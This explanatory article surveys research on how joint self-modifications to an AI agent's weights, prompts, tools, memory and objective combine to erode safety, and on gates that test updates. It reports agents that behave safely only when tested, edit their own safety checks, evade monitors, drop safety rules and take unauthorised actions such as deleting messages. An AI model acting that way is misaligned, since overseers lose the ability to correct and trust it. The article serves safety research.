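# Interactions between simultaneous kinds of self-modification in AI agents

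## What an AI agent can change about itself, and what it means for changes to interact

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps. It reads a request, takes an action such as running a search or editing a file, reads the result, and repeats this until the task is done. The simplest agents start every task from the same state. Others keep notes, rewrite their own instructions, write new tools, or train themselves on records of their own work. Researchers call these agents self-evolving or self-improving. A *self-modification* is a lasting change an agent makes to part of itself that affects its later behaviour.

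Such changes can weaken safety properties that the developers tested before release, such as refusing harmful requests. Researchers have mostly measured this effect for one part of the agent at a time. Newer systems change several parts together, and researchers do not yet know whether the combined risk is equal to the sum of the separate risks, or larger or smaller.

### The parts of an agent

An AI agent is built around a language model, a neural network whose behaviour depends on its *weights*, the numbers set during training. On its own, the model only takes in text and produces text. The program around it is the *scaffold*, which many papers call the harness. The scaffold contains the prompts (standing instructions that the model reads with every task), the tools (functions that the model can call, such as a search engine or a Python interpreter), the code that manages memory (text or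 records that the agent stores and later reads back), and the control flow (the code that determines what happens after each step and when the agent stops).

An agent's weights and scaffold depend on each other. *WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that answers questions using a retrieval tool. Better weights do not help if the scaffold never retrieves the right documents, nor does better retrieval if the model cannot put them together.

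An agent that improves itself also needs a standard of improvement. The *objective* is the reward or score that the agent is trained or selected to raise. The *evaluator* is the test, judge or scoring program that applies that standard and so determines which changes are kept. For a coding agent, the evaluator might be a suite of software tests. Only a few systems let the agent change its evaluator.

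Surveys of the field disagree about how much change makes an agent "self-evolving". *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) requires that the change come from the agent's own experience and have a lasting effect on how it acts, so obeying an instruction once does not count. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) also requires a signal that steers the changes towards better performance, which rules out an agent that only appends every conversation to a file. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the agent's own activity updates something reusable and that later behaviour changes as a result. This broader definition seems the right one for questions of safety, because unfiltered records can mislead an agent just as curated ones can.

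### Five kinds of change

Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, a little at a time so that the desired output becomes more likely. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which the model writes its own training material. Given a passage, the model lists implications of the text, trains on them together with the passage, and then answers questions without seeing the passage again. Its accuracy was 33.5% after training on the passage alone and 47.0% after training with the material SEAL had learned to write. Trying out one set of training material took 30 to 45 seconds, even with small models.

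Weight changes are also the hardest to undo. An operator can reload a saved copy of the old weights, but this discards everything the model has learned since, and nobody can precisely remove the effect of a single lesson. Lin and colleagues list this irreversibility among the features that distinguish weight changes from text edits. New lessons also disturb old ones. As SEAL made successive edits, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell.

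Changing a prompt means saving a different version of its text. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a prompt optimiser that has a model read the written traces of past attempts and propose a revised prompt. The optimiser tries the revision on a small batch of tasks and, if the score goes up, on a larger set. The weights stay fixed throughout. The search takes many trial runs, but the new prompt works from the next task onward, and restoring the old file restores the old prompt exactly. Removing one bad rule from a rewritten prompt is harder. The method in *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) avoids full rewrites by adding small, separate entries to a "playbook" and tracking which entries helped and which did harm.

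When an agent modifies its tools, it changes code. Voyager, an agent for open-ended game worlds, writes functions as it plays and saves the useful ones for later. A saved procedure or piece of code like this is called a *skill*. A skill is available as soon as it is in the library, and deleting it is quick, but deletion does not undo what the tool has already done, such as sending a message. Lin and colleagues also argue that a dangerous tool that proves useful will tend to survive every later round of selection, a mechanism they call a capability ratchet. Some agents also edit the rest of their scaffold. The system in *Self-Harness* (2026) groups its failed tasks by type of failure and then makes limited edits to its own instructions, tools and control code, while the model and the evaluator stay fixed.

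Memory is the easiest part to change, because the agent only has to write something down. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, tested one such system, ReasoningBank, which summarises each finished task in a short note and gives the model the most similar note when a new task arrives. The note has no effect until the agent retrieves it. Chen, Feng and colleagues point out that deleting a note may not undo its effects, because the agent may already have written a skill from it or copied it into a workflow rule, and those copies stay active. They also show that the effect of a sentence depends heavily on where it is stored. Suppose an agent reads that a certain user prefers the fastest option even when it costs more. On a web page, this is an unverified claim. Stored as a preference, it influences every later task for that user, and as a workflow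 rule it can commit money.

Changes to the objective are the rarest. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents that do a task evolve alongside agents that judge the results, such as a programmer and a code reviewer. The judge stays fixed between set checkpoints, where a challenger can replace it if the challenger scores higher on a fixed set of examples with known correct answers. The system can add a test to this set that measures whether the challenger rejects bad work that earlier judges let through. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old judge. Reinstating an old judge would be simple, but the agents that the search built under the replaced judge's guidance remain in the archive.

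These parts change at different speeds. *MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that changes both its skills and its weights. The agent can turn a failed conversation into a new written skill within seconds. Training the weights takes minutes to hours, and it starts only when enough records have accumulated and the user is asleep, in a meeting or away from the keyboard. The weights can therefore lag behind the skills by days. Much of the time, such an agent is using new instructions with an older model, in a combination that may be only a few hours old.

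### Writing a change down

A little notation helps to keep the cases apart. Gao and colleagues write the agent as a tuple, meaning an ordered list of its parts, and a self-modification as a function that turns one tuple into the next. With the five parts above, the state of an agent is

S = (W, P, T, M, O)

for weights, prompts, tools, memory and objective, and an update is

S′ = f(S, τ, y).

Here τ (tau) is the record of what the agent read, wrote and did during a task. The feedback y may be a pass or fail, a number or a written criticism. S′ is the new state. The function f is the *update rule*, the procedure that proposes, selects and installs changes.

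Suppose the agent finishes a task and stores a note about it. Only its memory changes, so S′ = (W, P, T, M′, O). If the agent also trains on the record that night, the result is (W′, P, T, M′, O). This is a *joint change*, in which two or more components of the same agent have changed, at once or in turn. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) defines an update function that can alter one component or several, and measures safety losses from several kinds of change separately. MetaClaw routinely makes joint changes. So does the system in *SIA* (2026), where a feedback agent rewrites the scaffold and also uses the task records to choose a method for training the weights.

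The published tuples usually have no separate component for the objective. Gao and colleagues keep the performance measure outside the agent, and Lin and colleagues include the agent's higher-level goals in its architecture. Making O a separate component makes it easy to see the awkward case of an agent that can change O, and therefore the standard by which it will judge its next change.

The single letter f also stands for several steps. In the more detailed version by Chen, Feng and colleagues, the agent generates candidate changes, selects one or none, and then installs the selected change, revises it or sets it aside. The selection uses a score for usefulness and a separate condition for permission. A *gate* is a check that a proposed change must pass before installation. The separation matters because a higher score shows only that a change is useful, so a gate that checks only the score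 will let through changes that are useful but harmful.

### The interaction effect

Take two changes, A and B, and a measured rate of unsafe behaviour, r. It could be the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful test requests that an agent carries out. Now test four versions of the agent: one with neither change, one with A only, one with B only and one with both. The *interaction effect* is

I = r(both) − r(A only) − r(B only) + r(neither).

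The formula subtracts the sum of the separate effects from the joint effect. The joint effect is r(both) − r(neither). The effect of A alone is r(A only) − r(neither), and likewise for B. The formula therefore subtracts r(neither) once and adds it back twice, which leaves it with a plus sign. Epidemiologists have long used the same expression for pairs of causes of disease. VanderWeele and Knol (2014) derive it this way in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, and *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* gives its usual name, the interaction contrast.

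Here is an invented example. Let A be a round of self-training and B a store of memories, and suppose the four agents carry out harmful requests at these rates:

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 2% | 6% |
| With A | 5% | 12% |

A alone adds 3 percentage points and B alone adds 4. If the effects added up, the agent with both changes would be at 2 + 3 + 4 = 9%. It is at 12%, so I = 12 − 5 − 6 + 2 = 3 points, which means the two changes compound on this *additive scale*.

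The same numbers look different on the *ratio scale*. A alone multiplies the rate by 2.5 and B alone multiplies it by 3, so if the effects multiplied, the agent with both changes would have a rate of 2% × 2.5 × 3 = 15%. Its actual rate is 12%, or 0.8 of that prediction, so on this scale the combined effect is less than the product of the separate effects.

In real data, too, the direction of an interaction can depend on the scale used to measure it. In the lung-cancer figures that VanderWeele and Knol use, the risk was 1.1 per thousand for people with neither smoking nor asbestos exposure, 6.7 with asbestos alone, 9.5 with smoking alone and 45 with both. Adding the separate effects predicts a joint risk of about 15 per thousand, which is far too low, while multiplying them predicts about 58, which is too high. VanderWeele and Knol conclude that if two factors each have some effect, they must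 interact on at least one of these two scales, additive or multiplicative. Saying that two changes "interact" without giving the scale therefore means little more than that both have an effect. *Compounding* is an interaction effect that makes the joint risk larger than the separate risks predict, so the term also has a definite meaning only when the scale is stated.

The additive scale is more useful for most decisions about safety because it measures the number of harmful acts. If each of the invented agents receives 1,000 harmful requests, reversing the self-training prevents 30 harmful acts in the agent without the memory store (50 down to 20) and 60 in the agent with it (120 down to 60). An operator who can retrain only one of them should pick the agent with the memories. The ratios would favor the other agent, since self-training multiplied the rate by 2.5 without the memories and only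 doubled it with them. VanderWeele and Knol make the same argument about asbestos. Removing it from smokers' homes first would save more lives, although the risk ratios would favor starting with nonsmokers' homes.

Many safety studies report the *refusal rate*, the share of harmful requests that an agent declines. A high refusal rate is good, so an interaction that makes things worse has a negative sign. An interaction effect can also be negative because rates cannot exceed 100%. If A alone raises the attack success rate from 2% to 60% and B alone raises it to 70%, the additive prediction for both is 128%, so the interaction effect will be negative however badly the two changes combine. A negative value near the top of the scale is therefore poor evidence that one change offsets the other.

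The formula also needs all four rates. A *one-change-at-a-time test*, which varies one component and keeps the others at their original setting, measures r(neither), r(A only) and r(B only), but not r(both).

### Order and feedback

The interaction effect describes four finished agents at one moment. It measures how the changed weights and the changed memory behave together, regardless of how each change came about. People often also use the word "interaction" for two things that do depend on that history.

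The order of two changes can matter because the update rule depends on the agent's current state. Making change A and then change B can produce a different agent from making B and then A. In symbols, f_B(f_A(S)) need not equal f_A(f_B(S)). When the results differ, the interaction effect I has two values. Continuing with the invented numbers, suppose the agent reaches 12% when it trains first and then builds its memory, but 7% in the reverse order. The interaction effect is +3 points in the first order and −2 in the second, so a researcher who tried only one order would report either compounding or its opposite.

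Measured examples so far concern performance. Kim and colleagues found that searching for a better scaffold gained almost nothing on mathematics problems until after a small weight update. Later changes can also overwrite earlier ones within a single component. Chen, Huang and colleagues ran GEPA on 50 tasks in which the agent had to ask the user for missing details, and the agent's accuracy on such tasks rose by 15.5 points. After they ran it on another 50 tasks, in which the user supplied everything and needless questions lowered the score, only 2.5 points of that gain remained. The experiment ran in only one order, so it doesn't show what the reverse order would have produced.

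The other is feedback, in which one change alters how the agent makes the next. It arises because, as Lin and colleagues observe, parts of f are often also parts of S. In *Self-Harness*, for example, the model that proposes edits to the scaffold works inside the current scaffold, so each accepted edit affects the conditions under which the model proposes the next.

Feedback can also run between components through the records that the agent learns from. When MetaClaw fails at a task and writes a skill to prevent the failure, the record of that task still has the low score the agent earned without the skill. Training on this record later would push the weights to correct a mistake that the skill had already corrected. Xia and colleagues therefore stamp every record with the version of the skill library and discard the old records whenever the library changes. They regard the remaining feedback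 as a benefit, since better weights should produce more instructive failures and better skills should produce better training records. *Carryover* is the passage of an effect from one component to another, as when a memory becomes training data. An unsafe habit could spread in the same way.

Feedback can be present even when the interaction effect is zero. For example, a stored note may have no effect on the agent's current behaviour because no test request retrieves it. The note would then appear harmless in all four rates, both alone and in combination. But if the next round of training uses the memory store, the note may influence the weights, and deleting it afterwards would not undo that. Detecting this feedback requires a test that lets the agent continue to change and then measures it again. Feedback from a change to the evaluator can reach further, because it can affect the selection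 of every later change, in any component.

Lin and colleagues hold that combined changes compound risk and that securing each component separately will not contain it. Others hold that combined changes can stay safe if each has to pass a check before installation, or if safety training covers the weights and the scaffold together. A more cautious view is that there is not yet enough evidence to decide, because most experiments have varied a single component or have measured performance and not safety.

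## The case that combined changes compound risk

The people who secure an agent that never changes can rely on earlier tests. A model that refused a harmful request at the last audit will probably still refuse it, and the agent has the same tools. Lin and colleagues base their case on the loss of this stability. If an agent can rewrite its weights, memory, tools and scaffold, each safeguard depends on parts that may have changed since anyone last tested them. The researchers describe seven "amplification effects" of self-modification and argue that these strengthen one another.

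### How the effects feed one another

The simplest effect is slow loss, which Lin and colleagues call generational accumulation. In their example, an agent loses 1% of its compliance with safety rules in each round of change. Each loss is too small to trigger a monitor, but after 50 rounds the agent has lost about 40% (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). This example involves no interaction between components. A single quantity falls over time, and the total loss is smaller than the 50% that adding fifty 1% losses would give.

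Memory alone can cause a lasting loss of safety. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports tests of agents that stored experiences only from harmless tasks. In a simulated household, the attack success rate rose sharply at first and then stayed high, and no model returned to its initial level of safety. The paper calls this loss "compounding", but uses the word to mean growth over time within one component.

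Lin and colleagues reach their stronger claim by linking the effects into chains. One chain begins with inheritance, which they call Lamarckian propagation, after the theory that offspring inherit traits their parents acquired during life. A later version of an agent receives the earlier version's memories and tools directly, so an error can survive without ever having been useful, and each round adds new errors to the old ones.

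Selection can also compound risk. Safety measures reduce performance somewhat, so a procedure that keeps the highest-scoring versions of an agent will tend to drop them (selective amplification). A safety test removes the openly unsafe versions, but it also favors any version that behaves safely only when tested, because that version passes without losing performance (deceptive evolution).

The capability ratchet keeps dangerous tools in the agent, where they can combine with new ones. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, and there are even more larger groups. Testers cannot try them all, so some combinations will behave in ways nobody foresaw (emergent unpredictability). The remaining effect, optimizer–optimizee collapse, arises when an agent can edit its own safety checks, which would let the other effects continue with nothing to stop them.

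The argument is strongest where changes to two components reinforce each other, as in the loop between memory and weights that Lin and colleagues describe. Suppose an agent stores a note that recommends an unsafe shortcut. The agent consults its memory when it judges which past attempts to learn from, so the note makes attempts that took the shortcut look better than they were, and the agent trains on them. The retrained model is slightly worse at recognising bad notes, and because it also decides what to store, more bad notes enter the memory before the next round of training.

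This loop requires both changes. With fixed weights, the model would keep rejecting bad notes about as well as it did at the start, and without memory, there would be no bad notes to distort its training. A developer who tested the memory with the original weights, and the training with an empty memory, would find two limited problems but miss that they make each other worse.

Lin and colleagues do not estimate the strength of the loop, which determines how far the growth goes. If each bad note leads, through training, to half a further bad note on average, the total from one note levels off at two (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). If each leads to more than one, the number rises every round. As evidence that self-reinforcing loops occur, they cite one study in which injected instructions entrenched themselves over successive rounds and another in which small disturbances grew into severe misalignment. By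 their description, neither study traced the whole path from memory to weights and back. Their own comparison of two open-source agents is evidence more about approval than about loops. Every harmful test change persisted in the agent that installed its updates automatically, and none did in the agent that waited for a person's approval.

Other surveys state the concern more cautiously. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open problem whether safety properties verified for single updates still hold when memories, weights, tools, permissions and evaluators change together. It adds that existing experiments on unsafe AI behaviour do not necessarily show that risk accumulates under self-improvement. Chen, Feng and colleagues likewise call drift through repeated selection "a possible mechanism".

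### A proof that two safe sets can make an unsafe one

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a more limited claim. Spera uses *capability* to mean something a system can do, such as recognising speech or querying a database. Some capabilities follow from a single other one, while those with a *conjunctive dependency* require the system to have several others at once. For example, Spera's travel assistant can book a flight only if it can both find the best price and check visa requirements.

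The theorem needs a few definitions. A rule S → T means that a system with every capability in the set S also gains those in the set T. The *closure* of a set A, written cl(A), is everything that a system starting with A can reach by applying the rules until nothing new appears. Let F be the set of forbidden capabilities. A set A is safe if cl(A) contains nothing from F, and the *safe region* R(F) is the collection of all safe sets. Spera's theorem states that R(F) is not, in general, closed under union:

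There exist A, B ∈ R(F) with A ∪ B ∉ R(F).

The smallest example has three capabilities, X, Y and Z, where Z is forbidden, and one rule, {X, Y} → {Z}, which means that a system with both X and Y can reach Z. X might be access to confidential records, Y the ability to send messages outside the company, and Z the ability to leak the records. A system with only X or only Y is safe because it can't reach Z. If an agent always did whatever it could reach, its rate of forbidden acts would be 0% with neither X nor Y or with only one of them, and 100% with both. The interaction effect would be 100 percentage points, but testing each change on its own would show a rate of 0%.

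The example depends on the conjunctive rule, because if every rule needed only one capability, a combined system could reach only what one of its parts could already reach. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have long studied how harmless permissions combine into dangerous ones. Spera's contribution is to apply that mathematics to AI systems that developers assemble from separately tested parts.

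Spera interprets A and B as two agents working together, so applying the theorem to two changes in one agent is an inference. The algebra allows this, because A can be the agent's original capabilities plus those from a new tool, and B the original capabilities plus those from a new memory. But this treats every self-modification as an addition, when training can also erode an ability and a new prompt can forbid an action. In Spera's model, capabilities are never lost, so adding one can never make a system safer. The model can therefore represent two changes that combine badly, but not a change that makes another one safer.

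The theorem also proves that such combinations are possible, but not how common they are. Spera found conjunctive dependencies in 42.6% of 900 records of multi-tool tasks. These are ordinary dependencies, like those in booking a flight, and Spera notes that they are not safety incidents. The figure shows that one ingredient of the problem is common, but not how often the result of such a dependency is forbidden.

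### The same pattern inside one agent

In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found cases of this kind in a single agent, with no attacker involved. In their example, one update changes the agent's prompt to add Bob to the group of people who may use any bank account the agent knows about, and another adds an account to the agent's memory. Bob can get into the account only if both updates are made, because the first gives him permission and the second gives the agent an account for him to use.

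The researchers used established methods to generate updates to an agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools, while keeping the weights of its model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, fixed. They then ran the agent on each task in four versions: unchanged, with one update, with the other, and with both. They kept a pair of updates only if the first three versions were safe and the agent could still do the task with either update alone. With the remaining pairs, the agent with both updates behaved unsafely in 22 of 157 cases on one benchmark, 2 of 11 on another and 19 of 1,243 on a third. In 18 of 716 eligible sets of three updates, the agent was safe with each single update and each pair, but unsafe with all three.

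This is direct evidence that separately harmless changes can be unsafe together. The rates are much less informative, and Zhang and colleagues say they did not aim to estimate how common such failures are in deployed systems. On the first benchmark, every task was a version of the same refund calculation, and every pair included the same newly made tool, so the 22 failures may largely reflect one risky tool. The experiment also discarded every update that was unsafe alone, which excluded cases where a second update might have cancelled the harm of the first. Because the weights never changed, the experiment did not test the loop between memory and training.

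### Why severe harm may need several changes at once

An agent that makes one unauthorised payment does limited damage. Compounding matters so much for catastrophes because they would require more things to go wrong together. Much of the concern is about *loss of control*, in which people can no longer reliably correct an AI system or shut it down. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI models, treats loss of control as requiring both strong capabilities and a propensity to use them. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a third condition, the ability to evade monitoring.

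Different self-modifications can supply different conditions for serious harm. New tools let an agent do more. Training on its own records may weaken its refusals. A memory makes a harmful habit last beyond the task in which it arose, and a skill may outlive the memory it came from. A weakened evaluator lets further harmful changes through. After any one of these changes, the agent may still do no serious harm because it lacks the means or a check catches it, but after all of them it may have neither protection.

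Huang and colleagues express the idea by multiplying their three scores. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three conditions holds independently in 10% of cases, so all three hold together in 0.1% of cases. A change that doubles one of them raises this to 0.2%, an increase of 0.1 points. Three such changes, one for each condition, would raise it to 0.4% if their effects added up, but the product is 0.8%. The changes therefore compound on the additive scale but do not interact on the ratio scale, where the risk grows by exactly 2 × 2 × 2. A developer who knew that the conditions multiplied could predict the joint risk from three separate tests. This fails if a condition starts at zero, as in Spera's example, because every separate test then returns zero, leaving nothing to multiply.

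Huang and colleagues tested their score by measuring the three factors in 13 frontier models and running the same models through 400 simulated cases of dangerous behaviour. The score correlated at 0.84 with the models' average failure rates. This correlation is strong partly because of the study's design. A case counted as a failure only if the model both completed the harmful objective and escaped the monitor, so the definition of failure already required several conditions to coincide. The study also compared different models rather than following one agent through successive changes.

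In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five models legitimate office and technical tasks, such as sorting a mailbox, and varied three conditions: whether the task was urgent, whether a summary of the agent's history left out the operator's prohibitions, and whether the agent was able to take a forbidden action, such as deleting messages. The agent always had a safe way to finish the task. Over 1,200 runs, neither leaving out the prohibitions nor making a forbidden action available caused much harm alone. Combining the two led agents to take unauthorised actions in up to 55% of runs, and in 62% of runs in ten further kinds of work.

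Part of this result is true by definition, because an agent cannot take a forbidden action that is not available. Among agents that could take the action, the informative comparison is between those that still had the prohibitions in view and those that did not. Removing the prohibitions from view resembles a change to memory, and making the action available resembles a change to tools. But the researchers set both conditions, so the experiment shows what happens when they coincide, not how often an agent would bring them about by changing itself.

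### One intact safeguard

The same experiment supports the reply that if harm needs several conditions together, blocking any one of them is enough to prevent it. Ying and colleagues repeated the runs in the ten further kinds of work with the prohibitions restored and the forbidden action still available, and the rate of unauthorised actions fell to 0%. Shortening the agent's history was harmless as long as the summary kept the prohibitions, but leaving them out raised the rate to 87%.

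Spera's framework leads to the same conclusion. It defines a *minimal unsafe set* as an unsafe set of capabilities that becomes safe when any one of them is removed. In the smallest example, {X, Y} is such a set, and removing either X or Y makes Z unreachable. Testing the capabilities separately misses the danger, but a defender can prevent it by removing any one of them. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends one such intervention, which is to limit an AI system to the permissions and opportunities to affect the world that its task requires. This can work even if nobody knows how the system's other properties have changed.

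The reply is sound for any one route to harm, but an agent may have several. An agent that can no longer send messages may still be able to leak records through a shared folder, so a defender has to block at least one member of every minimal unsafe set. Checking whether a given set is minimal and unsafe is quick, but there can be too many such sets to list. If a forbidden act takes ten steps and the agent has two different tools for each step, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal unsafe sets. The *Playbook* also reports that there is no clear consensus on which capabilities and propensities loss of control requires, so nobody can yet list the routes with confidence.

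The safeguard also has to stay intact. Ying and colleagues restored the prohibitions themselves, but in many self-modifying agents such rules are in a prompt or memory that the agent can rewrite. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend placing critical constraints outside everything the agent can optimise, much as computer hardware protects parts of memory from running programs. A safeguard there could survive changes to every other component, but it would still have to cover the new ways to cause harm that the agent's new tools create.

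## The case that combined changes can be kept safe

Some researchers propose testing the agent before each update takes effect and rejecting updates that make it worse, rather than relying on one fixed safeguard. If each test runs on the agent with all its earlier changes in place, it also covers the interactions between those changes, so nobody has to predict them. Other researchers think joint changes can improve safety, and have trained agents in which changing both the weights and the scaffold improved it more than changing either alone.

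### Testing the whole agent before each update

Let r be a fixed measure of risk, such as the attack success rate on one set of harmful requests. The agent starts as S₀ and becomes S₁, S₂ and so on up to Sₙ as it installs n updates. The total change in risk is the sum of the changes at each step:

r(Sₙ) − r(S₀) = [r(S₁) − r(S₀)] + [r(S₂) − r(S₁)] + … + [r(Sₙ) − r(Sₙ₋₁)].

Every intermediate agent appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last agents remain. This is true however the updates interact.

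The invented agent described earlier carries out 2% of harmful requests at first, 5% after self-training, 6% with a memory store and 12% with both. If it trains first, that step adds 3 percentage points, and installing the memory store then adds 7. Those 7 points are the 4 that the memory store adds on its own plus the interaction effect of 3. Testing misses the interaction only if each update is tried on a fresh copy of the original agent.

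A gate that rejects any update adding more than 5 points would therefore accept the memory store in the original agent and reject it in the self-trained one. It could also catch the failures that Zhang and colleagues found, in which two updates were safe alone but unsafe together, because it would test the agent with both updates regardless of which came first.

The sum is complete only if every change goes through the gate. If the operator tested MetaClaw's new skills but not its later training, the sum would not include any harm from training the weights around those skills.

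### Small losses that add up

Suppose that each of 50 updates raises the attack success rate by 0.5 points and the gate misses every increase. An agent that began at 2% would end at 27%. A tester would need about 11,000 harmful requests for each version of the agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a single rise from 2% to 2.5%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A few dozen requests per version would be enough to detect the full rise from 2% to 27%.

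Drug researchers call this kind of drift *bio-creep*. If each new drug only has to be about as good as the last, a long series of approvals can end with a poor drug. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for diagnostic software that keeps changing after approval. In one simulation, each new version lost 2.5 points on one of two accuracy measures and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measure that got worse switched with each version. An approval rule that compared each version with the one before it, and tolerated a loss of 5 points, let both measures fall well below their starting values. Rules that compared each version with every earlier approved version limited the decline.

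*TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) proves a similar result for AI systems that rewrite their own prompts. Its gate scores the system separately on several categories of task and tolerates a loss of up to η in each. If the gate compares each candidate with the current version, k accepted updates can lower the score in a category by k × η. If it compares each candidate with the starting version, the total loss is at most η + 2ε after any number of updates, where ε is the largest error in estimating a score. For example, with a tolerance of 5 points and a largest error of 2, the total loss is at most 9 points.

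Comparing with the start here means running the current agent, with all its changes, and comparing its score with the original agent's. This is different from testing an update on a copy of the original agent, which misses interactions between changes.

Hamm and Zhang also tried their gates on a small language model that rewrote its own prompt for six kinds of mathematics problem. When the gate checked only the average score, 13 of 30 runs at some point deployed a prompt that had lost more than 20 points on one kind of problem. The average was higher than at the start in all 13. These losses had all disappeared by the final prompt, so a test at the end would have missed them. With a gate tied to the starting scores or to the best scores so far, no run in 30 had such a loss. These were mathematics scores, and the experiments did not test the proposal to apply the method to refusals. Temporary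 losses would still matter for safety, because an agent could do harm before it recovered.

Agents can also accept changes that only seem to help because of chance. *PACE* (2026) describes agents that accepted any change that appeared to raise their score. They made between 13 and 21 changes per run, and when these were retested with the randomness removed, 72% to 100% were not real improvements. Stricter statistics help with a single decision, but errors accumulate over many decisions. If a gate has a 5% chance of passing any one harmful update, the chance that at least one of 50 harmful updates gets through is 92%. *SGM* (2025) therefore sets an error budget for the whole run. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) gives each new change a smaller share of such a budget, which keeps the total risk of error bounded even if the agent never stops proposing changes.

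Strict gates also reject useful changes. In the mathematics experiment, the model's average score rose by 44 points when the gate kept any change that improved the average, by 37 when it protected the starting scores, and by 34 when it protected the best scores so far.

### Harm that the test does not measure

The step-by-step sum uses one fixed measure of risk. If the test contains no request to leak records through a shared folder, an update that makes such leaks possible adds zero to the sum. Agents that write their own tools make this worse, because the test's designers could not have known which tools would exist.

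A test can also miss the loss of a backup. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) studied an agent that keeps login details for several people and has four written rules against using the wrong person's. With the agent's original model, either of two of these rules prevented nearly all misuse on its own, so deleting one changed almost nothing that a test could detect. In one run, the gate checked for harm on every trap task in its test batch and still accepted three deletions in a row. The resulting agent misused login details in 2.5% of runs with its original model and in 57.5% with a weaker model in the same scaffold.

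Swapping the model changes the weights, so this is an interaction between scaffold and weights. The deletions looked safe with the old weights but left too little protection for the new ones. Testing the whole agent again after the swap would reveal the harm, but So and colleagues assume the operator skips that test. Even an operator who ran the test would discover the harm only after the swap, when the rules were already gone and the new model seemed to be at fault.

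More performance testing made the problem worse in some cases. Safety rules reduce the agent's task success somewhat, and a larger test batch is better at detecting the small gain from deleting a rule. At one size of this reduction, all six agents kept their protection when a gate based on task success used batches of 20 tasks, but all six lost it with batches of 40. The backups survived when So and colleagues either locked the text of the safety rules or tested the agent repeatedly, each time with one of its remaining rules removed.

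### A cap on what the agent can become

These tests all describe an agent as it is now. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, ask what it could turn into. Their theory, which they revised in 2026, is about whether an agent that keeps modifying itself can still draw reliable conclusions from a limited amount of data. They divide self-modification into five axes:

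| Axis | What the agent changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | How it learns | A new learning rate |
| Representational | Which rules it can express | A retrieval memory |
| Architectural | How information flows between its parts | A planner or a tool router |
| Substrate | The kind of machine it runs on | A machine with a small fixed memory |
| Metacognitive | Which changes it considers and approves | A new gate |

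The axes do not correspond one-to-one with an agent's components, and the objective is not one of them. The theory assumes a fixed utility function, and the agent makes a change when it can prove that doing so will immediately raise its utility.

The central quantity is the *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A *predictor* is a rule that turns an input into an answer, and a *hypothesis class* is the set of predictors that a learner can choose from. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of points that its predictors can label in every possible way. Wang and colleagues give the example of a learner that labels numbers plus or minus according to the sign of a polynomial. Straight lines can give two numbers any combination of labels, but they can't label three numbers plus, minus, plus in increasing order, because a line crosses zero at most once.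 The class of straight lines therefore has a VC dimension of 2. A parabola can cross zero twice, which raises the VC dimension to 3, and each further degree adds one.

This matters because if a learner's class can fit any labels for its 100 training examples, even random ones, then fitting the actual labels is no evidence that the learner will be right about the next case.

A class is *learnable*, in the sense used here, if some finite number of examples is enough to find a predictor close to the best in the class, with high probability and whatever the source of the data. For a learner that never changes its class, this is textbook theory. A self-modifying agent moves from class to class, so Wang and colleagues define the *reachable envelope*, G, which contains every predictor in every class that the agent could arrive at by following its own rule for changing itself. They prove that

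G is learnable if and only if VC(G) ≤ K for some finite number K.

If the bound exists, a standard result gives the number of examples needed, which grows roughly in proportion to K. If it doesn't, no number of examples is enough for every problem in the envelope. For example, a polynomial learner that raises its degree whenever this improves its score on the data at hand has a finite VC dimension at every step. But if nothing stops the degree from rising, the envelope has no bound, and the guarantee is lost even though each step improved the score.

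Results for the other axes mostly follow from this one. An architecture affects learnability through the predictors it makes available. A better training method cannot restore the guarantee to an unbounded class of predictors. Moving to an equivalent computer does not affect learnability, but moving to one with a small fixed memory can destroy it.

The practical proposal is the *Two-Gate rule*. An agent may install a change only if it meets both of these conditions:

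- Validation margin: error(new) ≤ error(old) − (2ε + τ), where both errors come from a separate validation set.
- Capacity cap: every predictor in the new class belongs to a reference set, fixed in advance, whose VC dimension is at most K.

Here ε is the largest likely gap between a measured error and the true one. The rule counts it twice because the old version may be better than it looks and the new one worse. The remainder, τ (tau), is the real improvement that the rule guarantees at each step. The true error can therefore only fall, which rules out slow drift in that one measure and limits the number of changes. If the error starts at 30%, the best possible is 10% and τ is 1 point, the agent can make at most 20 changes.

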